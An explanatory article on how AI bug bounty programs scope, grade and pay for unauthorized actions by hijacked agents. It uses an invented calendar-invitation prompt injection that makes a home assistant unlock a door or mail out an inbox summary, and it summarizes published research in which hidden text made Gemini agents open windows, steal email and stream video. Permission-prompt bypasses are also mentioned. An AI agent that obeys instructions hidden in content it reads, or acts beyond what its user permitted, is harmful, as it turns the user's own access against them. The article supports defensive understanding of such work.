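# How AI bug bounty programs grade unauthorized actions by agents

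## What is a vulnerability reward program, and what is an unauthorized agent action?

A vulnerability reward program, more often called a bug bounty, is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products under published rules. Google has run one for its web services since November 2010. Some companies handle the reports themselves. Others use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which receives the reports, checks many of them for the company and keeps a reputation score for each researcher.

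For most of their history these programs dealt with errors in ordinary code, such as a server that gives one customer another customer's records. AI developers have since opened them to flaws in AI models, and lately to flaws in agents. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can send messages, delete files, buy things and run code as well as write. A stranger who steers somebody else's agent may be able to open that person's front door or collect their private mail. Companies that pay for reports of such attacks have to decide how severe each one is, and their ratings sometimes differ.

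### The path of a report

A report's success depends on its proof of concept, a working demonstration that the flaw exists and does harm. In the February 2025 version of its general program rules, Google describes a good report as one with an accurate description, a proof of concept that shows the problem quickly, steps that reproduce it reliably and a short analysis of the impact. Google also expects a valid attack scenario, which explains how an attacker would use the flaw against a victim. Researchers may target only their own accounts, so in practice a researcher demonstrating such an attack acts as both attacker and victim.

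Google's rules are not fully consistent about how much a reporter must show. Google judges impact by what the report demonstrates and disregards what the flaw might allow. But it also bases rewards on the flaw's maximum impact, and says it routinely pays more when the reporter failed to notice how serious the flaw was. This matters for agents because a researcher who has made an assistant switch on a lamp may or may not have shown that it would also unlock a door.

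The next step is triage, the program's first judgment of whether a report is valid, in scope and new, and how severe the flaw is. HackerOne's *Report States* gives the usual sequence. A report starts as "new". If HackerOne's staff do the first check, the report then waits for the company's team to confirm the finding and its severity. It becomes "triaged" once the company has validated it and passed it on for repair. The researcher may then test the repair, and the report ends as "resolved". If the checkers cannot reproduce the flaw, they ask for more information, and the report closes automatically after 30 days without an adequate answer.

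The software company GitLab publishes its internal instructions for this work as *HackerOne Process*. Under these instructions, an engineer reviews HackerOne's validation, can reproduce the flaw in a dedicated test area, and decides whether the report is out of scope, a duplicate, informative or a description of an intended feature. If none of these applies, the engineer calculates a severity score, opens an internal ticket with a due date and marks the report as triaged.

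Most reports are rejected. Meta (2025) counted around 13,000 submissions to its program that year, of which almost 800, about one in sixteen, were valid. This ratio is a poor measure of how strictly reports were judged, because anyone can submit anything, and what people submit has changed. HackerOne's report volume rose 22% in the third quarter of 2026 over the quarter before, and the platform now uses AI agents to close clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates, according to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (2026). On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source program for the rest of the year, blaming a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026).

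Once a report is judged valid, the program sets its severity and payout. The flaw is then fixed and sometimes disclosed. Payment need not wait for the fix. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* advises customers to pay once they accept that a flaw is real and needs repair.

A case at Meta illustrates the process from report to public disclosure. Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security firm AppSecure, found that Meta's AI chatbot let users see other people's private prompts and the answers to them. He reported it on 26 December 2024, Meta deployed a fix on 24 January 2025, and he received $10,000. The flaw became public in July 2025, when Hodkasia told the news site TechCrunch about it (Çıtak, 2025, *Meta paid a $10,000 bounty for a major AI privacy flaw*).

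### Accepted, severe, paid, public

Those steps produce four separate results, which people often confuse when they argue about a bounty. A company can accept a report but grade it low, grade a flaw as severe but pay the finder nothing, or pay well without telling anyone.

Even the word "accepted" is ambiguous. Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates*, a page for researchers, lists the status "Informational" among the rejected statuses, although the same table marks such a submission as valid. The status means that the company regards the flaw as an acceptable business risk, or sees no effect on itself or its users. Bugcrowd's page for customers lists the same status under "accepted" and defines it as a flaw that is reproducible but that the company will not fix. A researcher could therefore say that a report was rejected while the company says that it accepted the same report.

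HackerOne's counterpart, "informative", likewise means that the report contains valid information but needs no action, and programs often use it to signal that they accept the risk. It does not affect the researcher's reputation score. "Not applicable" means the program found no valid, reproducible issue, and it lowers the score by five points. Duplicates also cause grievances, because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and later reporters may receive nothing for a valid finding.

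Anyone can reword instructions hidden in ordinary text, so two researchers may report the same flaw with quite different wordings. HackerOne lets a program treat such reports as duplicates if a single fix resolves them all. Once the company has declared the flaw fixed, though, HackerOne and Bugcrowd both treat a way around the fix as a new report, and on Bugcrowd it is again eligible for a reward.

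Severity is the program's estimate of how much harm a flaw can do, usually given as a tier such as Critical, High, Medium or Low. Bugcrowd uses priorities from P1, the most severe, to P5. In the April 2024 version of its rating taxonomy, Bugcrowd calls these priorities a baseline and leaves the final rating to the company that owns the program.

The reward for a report depends on the severity of the flaw, the importance of the affected product and the quality of the write-up. Under Google's February 2025 rules, a flaw that leaked users' personal information earned $13,337 on an ordinary google.com service and $500 on the least important class of acquired or sandboxed applications. Google then multiplied the amount by 1.5 for an exceptional report and halved it for a poor one, so two people reporting the same flaw could receive amounts that differed by a factor of three. Other programs also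 add bonuses, as OpenAI did in November 2026 according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Because payouts reflect more than the danger of the flaw, comparing two companies' payouts gives weak evidence about which of them takes a given harm more seriously.

Paying a reward does not by itself commit a company to tell users about the flaw. Meta's bounty program for its Muse agent had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings by November 2026, and the disclosure that month described five of them, by the count in eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. Google asks researchers for reasonable advance notice before they publish a flaw themselves, and those who give none usually forfeit the reward.

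### CVSS and CVE

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the specification. In versions 3.x and 4.0, scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 or above Critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database last updated in June 2024, lists these bands and warns that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". The database's staff score only the innate characteristics of a flaw and leave each organization to adjust for its own circumstances. If a vendor publishes no details, the staff assume the worst and assign 10.0, so a top score may reflect missing information rather than a known severe flaw.

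A CVE is a public identifier that lets users and scanning software track a known flaw. The catalogue holds one record per flaw, and partner organizations around the world assign and publish the records. Their purpose, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, is to let security staff be sure they are discussing the same issue. A flaw should have a record only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that somebody can read, alter or block something they should not. Users can learn of a flaw from its CVE record, which is independent of any bounty.

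### When an agent's action is unauthorized

An agent's action is unauthorized if neither its user nor its operator (whoever set the agent up) asked for it or permitted it. Older security checks do not test for this. A door lock or a mail server checks whether a command arrives with valid credentials. An agent normally uses its user's credentials, so a hijacked agent passes the check even though the user did not want the command carried out.

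Two of the Muse findings show the difference. The largest award, $300,000, went to a researcher who got into conversations and access tokens on Meta's pre-release test machines because an authentication check trusted data that outsiders could supply. Meta paid $90,000 for another finding, in which a malicious web page imitated the messages of Muse's own browsing tool and the agent then performed actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Both flaws were in an agent product, but only the second involved an unauthorized action by the agent. In the first, a server let in someone who had no right to access it. Google draws a similar line, counting an issue as an AI issue if interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

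The example used from here on is an invented home assistant that can read its user's mail and calendar and control the lock on the front door. A stranger sends the user a calendar invitation with instructions for the assistant placed among the ordinary details in its description. Later the user asks what is on the calendar today. The assistant fetches the calendar, the invitation's text enters the model's input next to the user's question, and the model follows the stranger's instructions.

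In version A, the assistant unlocks the front door. In version B, it emails a summary of the user's inbox to the stranger. In version C, it only gives a misleading answer, perhaps that the afternoon's appointment has moved to another day.

Versions A and B are close to examples that Google gave when it launched its AI program in October 2025. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that summarizes all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. Google calls attacks of the first sort, which change a victim's account or data with a security impact, "rogue actions". NoypiGeeks describes a real past flaw in which an attacker used a calendar event to open a person's smart shutters and turn off the lights.

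All three versions rely on indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Microsoft (2025) defines the underlying fault as a language model misinterpreting data as instructions, with consequences ranging from theft of the user's data to unintended actions with the user's credentials. The fault is hard to remove because the model receives both the user's request and the hidden instructions as words in its input, and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

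A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to make a model break its own content rules, for instance by producing text that its developer trained it to refuse. The user who writes the prompt also receives the result. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker writes the instructions and the victim is someone else, who is using the agent in good faith. The two can share a technique, since the hidden text in an invitation may need to bypass the model's safeguards just as a jailbreak does. But if the user of the home assistant had typed the stranger's instructions and the door had opened, nothing unauthorized would have happened. OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened on 25 March 2026, makes the same distinction. It accepts reports of attacker text that hijacks "a victim's agent" and excludes jailbreaks, apart from private campaigns on particular harms (OpenAI, 2026).

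When Microsoft introduced severity grades for AI flaws in 2023, its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* stated that "the ability to inject (part of) a prompt is not in itself a vulnerability". An injection becomes one if the injected text substantially changes what the model does. Irrelevant information in the invitation would not count, but an instruction that sets the model to a completely different task would. Severity then depended on whom the altered response reached. Microsoft left effects that reached only the attacker out of scope and graded effects on other users higher.

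Versions A and B meet that test easily. Version C arguably does too, at least if the misleading answer is a real departure from the task, because the person who reads it is not the attacker. Microsoft later tightened the definition. Its November 2024 severity table required prompt injection to have a specific security impact, such as the theft of another user's data or a privileged action on that user's behalf. If an attacker only influences the output, the table assigns no severity tier and lists the case as a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately under its responsible AI principles. The stranger's invitation in version C may be as cunning as the one in version A, and the user may miss an appointment because of it, but it no longer counts as a security flaw under the 2024 table.

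## Which unauthorized actions can be reported for a reward?

Under Microsoft's 2024 table, version C of the calendar attack is out of scope, so it never receives a severity tier. Scope rules have this effect in every program, and exclusion is worse for a researcher than any grade. A researcher can dispute a Low rating, but an out-of-scope finding has no rating to dispute and usually earns no money, whatever the agent did to the victim.

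A company may still accept reports of problems that it excludes from rewards. According to a July 2024 copy of its older security program, OpenAI paid nothing for model issues, apart from rare awards for academic research, but it had a separate form for reporting them and promised legal protection to people who studied them within its rules.

### What AI vendors accept

The widest survey of these rules is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). Piao, Li and Woods took 264 AI vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists, looked for each vendor's disclosure policy, and recorded which AI flaws it accepted or ruled out. Two of them separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). USENIX Security 2026 accepted the paper.

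The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors (36%). Another 40% ran a paid program, and 24% took reports without paying. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws, and 33 programs published reward information that covered them. A security researcher who had hijacked an agent could therefore look up a possible reward at about one vendor in eight.

Piao and colleagues counted how often policies named a type of flaw as accepted or excluded. Each acceptance rate in the study is a share of those mentions, so its base is much smaller than 264.

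| Type of AI flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination (a model's false statements), but its body gives 14%, which matches the counts. The 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection counts only the few vendors that have a rule on it. Ten of all 264 vendors accept it, which is less than 4%.

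Vendors most readily accepted flaws that they defined by result, such as access to another customer's data, and were less consistent about flaws defined by technique. An agent hijack can be defined either way. If a stranger's invitation makes an assistant open a door, a researcher can report it as a prompt injection or as an unauthorized action, and whether the vendor accepts the report may depend on which of the two its policy lists.

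A vendor whose policy never mentions AI may still accept an AI report. Piao and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a coding agent company that had no AI clause in its policy but patched a flaw that let an attacker run arbitrary code through a prompt injection. Seven vendors refused AI reports outright. Tripadvisor's exclusion, from December 2018, was the earliest AI clause in the study, and the bank Nubank described its exclusion as temporary. A vendor with such an exclusion would reject reports of all three versions of the calendar attack.

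The study's policy data end in August 2025, so they miss Google's AI program of October 2025 and OpenAI's safety bounty of March 2026. The study lists OpenAI among eight vendors that accepted reports of AI issues only through a separate, unpaid channel, which is no longer true of OpenAI.

### Reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all leave jailbreaks out of their public programs, but for different reasons.

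In its first scope table for AI products, Google (2023) excluded hallucinations and jailbreaks in a user's own session, and pointed to a separate channel for such content problems. Google explained a year later, in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, that jailbreaks typically affect only the session of the person who writes them, so their harm to users is hard to assess. It also found no good rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same, which it would need to pay only the first reporter, and suspected that the supply of jailbreaks might be endless.

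OpenAI's main objection is that model security issues are hard to fix individually. Its older policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, called them "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". OpenAI kept this reasoning for the safety bounty, telling researchers that it pays for bug fixes and cannot reward requests for general product improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. It also considers how much harm a bypass does, so a jailbreak that produces rude language or facts that a search engine would find does not qualify. OpenAI may still pay for an unlisted flaw if it gives a direct path to user harm and the researcher can name discrete steps to fix it.

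Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from the bounty because they concern what the model writes, while the program is for finding vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code. Anthropic asks researchers to email those reports to a different address. The exclusion is not a judgment about how serious a jailbreak is.

Only some of these reasons apply to indirect prompt injection. Google's point about a user's own session doesn't apply when the attacker and the victim are different people. The objections about duplicates and repair apply to hidden instructions as much as to jailbreaks, yet Google and OpenAI accept reports of hijacked agents. The deciding factor therefore seems to be whether someone other than the attacker is harmed.

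Google paid for reports of abuse risks, so a report could qualify for a reward even if the problem had no clean fix. According to Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a copy from March 2025, a security vulnerability requires a fix, whereas abuse risks are often part of a product feature and call for protections against misuse at scale.

Other vendors in the study mostly gave practical reasons for excluding AI flaws. Piao and colleagues counted eight that said the flaws had too little demonstrable impact, seven that considered the behavior expected of a model, and five that said the flaws were hard to reproduce. Four cited low risk, including GitHub, which accepted that risk as a trade-off between security and usability.

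0DIN, a bounty program for generative AI, accepts both kinds of flaw but classifies them separately. Its *Program Scope* has a class for prompt injections that cause unauthorized actions in an application, while a separate class for models covers jailbreaks that affect only the model's output.

### Does Google exclude prompt injection?

Press accounts differ on whether Google's October 2025 AI bug bounty program covers prompt injections. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed prompt injections among the vulnerabilities the program covers.

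Judging by its own statements, Google excludes fewer prompt injections than SecurityWeek reported. Its list of qualifying bugs, as relayed by OODA Loop, includes the door and mail attacks, which would be ineligible if Google excluded every prompt injection. Google's 2023 table already accepted injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or assets.

Google's reason for the exclusion supports the same reading. In the passage SecurityWeek quotes, Google argues that a reward program is the wrong format for "content-related issues", and Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* likewise directs content-based safety concerns elsewhere. An injection that opens a door is hardly a content issue. SecurityWeek's list of accepted attacks includes modifying a victim's account or data, and hidden instructions are an obvious way to do this through an assistant.

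Google appears to exclude direct injection, in which users type the manipulative text themselves and receive the result, and to judge indirect injection by its effect on the victim. An indirect injection that only changes the wording of an answer would still count as a content issue.

### Exclusions that can cover attacks with a victim

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 7 April 2026, covers the company's consumer assistant. Like Google, Microsoft excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Two other exclusions can rule out attacks that do affect someone else.

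One of Microsoft's exclusions covers vulnerability patterns for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations". A company already working on a fix for a whole class of flaws has good reason not to pay for each new instance. But Microsoft does not list the patterns, so researchers cannot tell in advance whether a finding fits one. Indirect prompt injection could be such a pattern, and on a broad reading the clause would exclude most hijacks of Copilot.

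The other exclusion covers flaws that require extensive or unlikely user actions. Microsoft doesn't say how unlikely an action must be, and attacks on assistants often depend on the user doing something. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes an attack through calendar invitations that took effect after the user had asked the assistant for a summary of the calendar and thanked it. The attack targeted Google's assistant, so Microsoft never judged it. But summarizing appointments is a basic use of a calendar assistant, and many people thank chatbots, so a program would have to interpret "unlikely" broadly to exclude this attack.

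Microsoft says excluded issues "typically" earn nothing. It reviews each submission individually and may pay for an excluded one under a separate standard policy, but it can reject any report at its sole discretion. It pays nothing for Low-severity flaws, even those in scope.

Microsoft ran a separate program for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, for a hacking event in February and March 2026. It also would not pay for flaws in an agent that a customer had designed insecurely, or for flaws that Microsoft resolved by changing only the documentation. Anthropic, by contrast, may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a risk.

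Anthropic's most distinctive exclusion concerns Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto-accept-edits mode, the agent may change any file in its working folder. Other software on the machine sometimes executes those files, so a change can cause code to run that the user never reviewed. Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible for this and does not consider it a vulnerability.

In effect, Anthropic treats turning on the mode as permission for the edits and whatever follows from them. One can defend this on the grounds that the user chose convenience over control, and that a company could hardly offer a setting if it accepted liability for every consequence of it. But people who allow edits may be thinking only of changes to text and not foresee that another program will run the result. The clause also does not mention edits that an attacker caused by hiding instructions in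 material the agent read. The user allowed edits in general but did not want these.

Anthropic also addresses flaws that bypass the permission prompt, which Claude Code shows to ask for approval before it runs a command. Running a command without this approval is one of the clearest unauthorized actions an agent can commit. Anthropic still welcomes reports of these flaws, but it is working on a general fix and expects to close reports as duplicates if that fix will cover them. Microsoft's clause on broad mitigations has a similar effect on researchers, but Anthropic names the affected class of flaws, so researchers can decide whether a report is worth their time.

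### The calendar invitation in each program

The table gives the likely results if each of the four companies had built the home assistant and applied the same principles to it. These results are inferred from the published clauses.

| Program | A: the door opens | B: a mail summary goes to the stranger | C: the answer is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | In scope | In scope | Out, unless the manipulation persists |
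| OpenAI | In scope if reproducible | In scope if reproducible | Probably out |
| Microsoft | In scope, unless a broad mitigation is pending | In scope, unless a broad mitigation is pending | Out, as a content issue |
| Anthropic | Probably in scope, unless a setting allowed it | Probably in scope, unless a setting allowed it | Probably out, as a matter of model output |

Version A qualifies most easily at Google, whose published examples include almost the same attack. At OpenAI, it counts as a harmful action by a hijacked agent if it works at least half the time. It also meets Microsoft's requirements that the attack have a victim and involve only ordinary user behavior, because the user only asks what is on the calendar.

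Anthropic's decision is the hardest of the four to predict. Its policy does not list prompt injection as accepted or excluded, but opening a door goes beyond model content, so the jailbreak clause should not apply. But if the user had turned on a setting that let the assistant operate the lock without asking, Anthropic could extend its reasoning about auto-accept-edits and hold the user responsible.

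The programs treat Version B in much the same way. OpenAI lists leaks of a user's sensitive information alongside harmful actions. A setting that lets an assistant send email without confirmation would raise the same question of responsibility under Anthropic's program.

Version C qualifies for a reward almost nowhere, even though a stranger has deliberately deceived the user, because the answer changes nothing in the user's account and reveals nothing to the stranger. Piao and colleagues found that 5% of vendors accept reports about content safety, while discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents they linked to vendors. Those incidents come largely from press coverage, which favors visible failures, and they are weak evidence of how often anyone plants a false answer on purpose.

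A researcher could still bring version C into Google's scope by showing a lasting effect. According to SecurityWeek, Google accepts attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. An invitation that altered the assistant's stored memory and made the assistant misreport appointments every day would probably qualify, while one that caused a single wrong answer would not.

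## How does Google rank and price harmful agent actions?

Google would probably pay for versions A and B of the calendar attack, but at different rates. Its AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which opened on 6 October 2025, sets the base reward by the kind of harm and the importance of the product with the flaw. A panel then adjusts the amount for the report's quality and novelty.

Google used to price AI flaws differently. It published its first reward criteria for them on 26 October 2023 (Google, 2023) and handled many of the reports through its abuse program. Under the March 2025 copy of that program's rules, Google graded each report on impact and probability. Impact covered privacy loss, financial loss, other harm and the number of users at risk. Probability covered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID, and how likely the victim was to notice. A report rated high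 on both could earn $13,337, while one rated medium on probability could earn at most $5,000.

Under the old rules, a researcher who had made an assistant unlock a door could not know the reward without guessing how likely the panel would consider the attack to be. The 2025 table has no probability scale, which makes rewards easier to predict. It also raised the maximum reward for a single AI flaw, before bonuses, from $13,337 to $20,000.

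### Categories of harm and tiers of product

Google labels the program's eight categories S1, S2 and A1 to A6, according to TechRadar. The letters apparently stand for security and abuse. The table lists the categories in Google's order, with the base rewards that the press reported in October 2025.

| Category | What the attack does | Reported base reward |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | Up to $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
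| S2: Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | Up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
| A1: Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web content on a Google-branded site, where it can deceive other users | Up to $5,000 |
| A2: Model theft | Extracts the confidential parameters of a model | Up to $5,000 |
| A3: Context manipulation | Persistently alters a victim's AI environment, such as an assistant's memory | Up to $5,000 |
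| A4: Access control bypass | Extracts data that access rules should have protected | Below $5,000 |
| A5: Unauthorized product use | Turns on Google's server-side features without authorization | Below $5,000 |
| A6: Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops a product from working for someone else | $100 in standard products |

SecurityWeek reported the amounts for rogue actions and exfiltration. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a $5,000 limit for phishing enablement and model theft, and Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists the same limit for context manipulation. The program's lowest reward is $100, for denial of service, according to Miliani (2025) in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*. An ordinary rogue-action report on a flagship product can therefore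 earn 200 times that amount.

Flagship products are the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, including Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier contains the developer tool AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications. Most other AI features in Google's products fall into the "other" tier.

It is unclear which product tier a home assistant belongs in. Google's best-known example of a rogue action involves Google Home, but the reported list of flagship products does not include it. If a stranger's invitation unlocks a door through the Gemini app, the flagship reward should apply. If it unlocks the same door through an assistant built into a home device, the panel might place the flaw in a lower tier, although the harm to the victim is the same.

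### Report quality, novelty and the panel

Miliani quotes Google as saying that the AI program uses the same multipliers for report quality and novelty as its general program, and that they can raise a reward to $30,000. In February 2025, the general program paid half the base amount for a poor report and 1.5 times the base amount for an exceptional one. If those values still held in October, the quality multiplier alone would raise the reward for an exceptional report of a $20,000 rogue action to $30,000. Novelty could then add nothing to that reward, so it may matter mainly for reports that are less than exceptional.

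To qualify, researchers must verify the finding themselves and show a clear threat, risk or vulnerability in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Findings are harder to verify in an agent than in ordinary software. Looking back on its first year of AI bounties, Google said its staff sometimes couldn't reproduce the behavior even from a well-written report with a clear video. Closely related models respond differently to the same words, and a flaw may vanish and return as Google adjusts a model. The same model can also respond differently under identical conditions. When an attempt failed, the staff could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the attack worked about once in a hundred tries. A careful researcher may receive a lower quality rating, or no reward, because the model behaves inconsistently.

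A single panel now reviews every report, and if an attack fits more than one abuse or security category, the panel pays the highest amount available among them. Suppose the stranger's invitation changes the home assistant's stored memory, which later causes the assistant to send private mail to the stranger. If the report shows only the changed memory, it counts as context manipulation, worth up to $5,000. If it also shows the leak, the panel can pay for exfiltration, worth up to $15,000. Researchers therefore have good reason to demonstrate the full consequences of an attack.

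### The price of a door and the price of a mailbox

Version A, the unlocked door, is a rogue action, and version B, the mailed inbox summary, is sensitive data exfiltration. The table below applies the February 2025 quality multipliers to the reported base rewards. The results are upper limits because Google gives its base rewards as "up to" an amount.

| Attack and product tier | Poor report | Ordinary report | Exceptional report |
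|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, flagship | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Version A, standard | $7,500 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| Version B, flagship | $7,500 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| Version B, standard | $7,500 | $15,000 | $22,500 |
| Version B, other | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |

The kind of harm changes the reward only in flagship products, where Google pays $20,000 for unlocking a door (version A) and $15,000 for leaking mail (version B). In standard products, it pays $15,000 for either attack.

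Report quality affects the payment more than the type of harm or the product tier does. An exceptional report of leaked mail in a standard product can earn $22,500. That is more than an ordinary report of an unlocked door in a flagship product earns, and more than twice what a poor report of the unlocked door earns. The payment alone therefore doesn't show which harm Google considers worse.

The kind of harm usually matters more than report quality, however, between the two highest-paying categories and the rest. Even an exceptional report of context manipulation would earn only $7,500, the same as a poor report of leaked mail in a flagship product. Better quality can make up the difference only at the bottom of the range, where a poor report of leaked mail in an "other" product earns $5,000.

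### Why does changing something rank above leaking it?

Google's announcement of the program did not explain why rogue actions come first, but the order matches its practice elsewhere. A March 2025 copy of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* listed rewards of $20,000 for a flaw that let an attacker modify data and $13,337 for one that gave read access to a customer's project.

One argument for the order is that an attacker who can change an account can often read it too. For example, an attacker who makes an agent add a mail-forwarding rule will receive every later message. Changes can also cause physical harm, as when an agent unlocks a door. And they can destroy data, whereas a leak leaves the owner's copy intact.

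The main argument against the order is that a leak cannot be undone. The user of the home assistant can lock the door again as soon as they notice it is open, perhaps before anyone has come in, but they cannot take back a summary of their inbox once the stranger has read it. Under this argument the ranking should depend on the action, since a burglary is worse than the leak of a dull inbox, but the leak of a medical diagnosis may be worse than a door left open for ten minutes.

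The two categories also overlap. To leak the mail in version B, the assistant has to send a message from the victim's account without the victim's authorization. Google's examples treat this as exfiltration. But because the panel pays the highest applicable amount, a researcher could argue that sending the message also changed the account and should earn the flagship reward for a rogue action.

### Lights, windows and the 2025 calendar research

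*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) contains the best-documented test of how such actions compare. Engadget reported the researchers' calendar attack on Gemini. They demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts.

In Gemini, one model plans how to meet a request, and separate agents for Calendar, Gmail or Google Home carry out the steps with their own tools. The attacks worked as in the calendar example, except that the stranger could also hide the instructions in an email or a shared document. Once the user's question had brought the hidden text into the conversation, the planning model could call on an agent the user had never mentioned, including the one that controls home devices.

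In this way the researchers opened windows and switched on a boiler. In other scenarios, they deleted calendar events, took emails, located the user through the web browser and streamed video of them through Zoom. The attacker needed no special equipment or knowledge of Gemini's internal workings.

Nassi and colleagues rated these results by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cybersecurity risks in cars. They scored each attack for financial, operational, safety and privacy impact and kept the highest of the four scores. For likelihood, they averaged the scores for six factors, such as the expertise required and how much the victim has to do. An attack would average about 2.7 out of 3, which is in their top band, "very likely", if a lay person could prepare it in a day and send it at any time, knowing only the victim's email address, and an ordinary question set it off.

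For attacks in that band, their scale can be compared with Google's prices in a flagship product.

| What the hijacked assistant does | Impact (Nassi and colleagues) | Resulting risk | Google's base reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the user false information | Minor | Medium | Probably none, as a content issue |
| Turns off the lights | Moderate | High | Up to $20,000, or none without a clear security impact |
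| Opens a window | Severe | Very High | Up to $20,000 |
| Sends the user's emails to an attacker | Critical | Critical | Up to $15,000 |

The researchers rate leaking the emails as more serious than opening the window, the reverse of Google's order. They rate turning off the lights as a minor operational problem because the user can easily switch them back on, but as a moderate safety problem because it affects the user's surroundings. They rate opening the window as severe because a burglar could climb through it.

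The researchers' grades also involve judgment. Their finding that 73% of the threats posed a High to Critical risk depends on where they drew the lines, and they wanted to show that industry underestimates these attacks. They reserve Critical for physical outcomes that may threaten life, so someone who expected a violent intruder could give an unlocked door that grade. But their scale separates reversible nuisances from dangerous acts, while Google's table puts both in one category.

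Google's table requires a rogue action to have "a clear security impact". Unlocking a door has one, but turning off a lamp may not. The launch report carried by OODA Loop lists an earlier calendar flaw, which opened shutters and turned off lights, as an example of a rogue action, but that was the journalist's classification. If Google agreed, a researcher could earn the same $20,000 for the lights as for the door; otherwise, they might earn nothing. The panel could also pay less than the maximum for an action that is easy to reverse, but the published amounts don't show whether it does.

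Some programs grade actions by how long their effects last. For attacks on agents, 0DIN rates temporary changes to private data Low and configuration tampering Medium if it has security implications.

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, when the older abuse rules still applied to AI flaws. Google asked for 90 days to develop defenses. In a statement that June, it described the attacks as theoretical, although the researchers had recorded them on video against a live product. Google also thanked the researchers and listed its new defenses, including classifiers that detect hidden instructions and extra confirmation requests before sensitive actions. It has since fixed the specific flaws, according to Android Authority.

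Google already sorts actions by how dangerous they are, since its engineers had to decide which ones were sensitive enough for the assistant to ask for confirmation. The reward table could use a similar distinction to grade unauthorized control of a lock differently from unauthorized control of a lamp.

### What Google has paid

Most of Google's payments have been far below the maximum. In the first year after October 2023, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make changes, similar to the rate in Google's other programs. If Google paid only for those reports, the average payment was a little over $2,000.

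Payments then rose quickly. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 AI reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or more than $5,000 per report. Google had paid over $430,000 for AI issues by the time it launched the AI program in October, so the Tokyo event probably accounted for most of the total.

Google paid over $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025 and $482,000 for abuse reports unrelated to AI, according to SecurityWeek. Sources differ on how much of the AI total came through the new program. heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* gives $390,000, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000. Either amount is large for a program less than three months old at the end of the year. AI flaws made up about a twentieth of the $17.1 million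 that Google paid across all its programs.

These totals overlap, since the $430,000 includes rewards Google paid in 2025 before the new program opened. They also don't quite agree, because at least $500,000 of the 2025 total came from outside the new program, which is more than the $430,000 Google said in October it had paid for AI issues since 2023. The later figure may include rewards the earlier one left out, perhaps from the Chrome program, which added categories for AI features in 2025.

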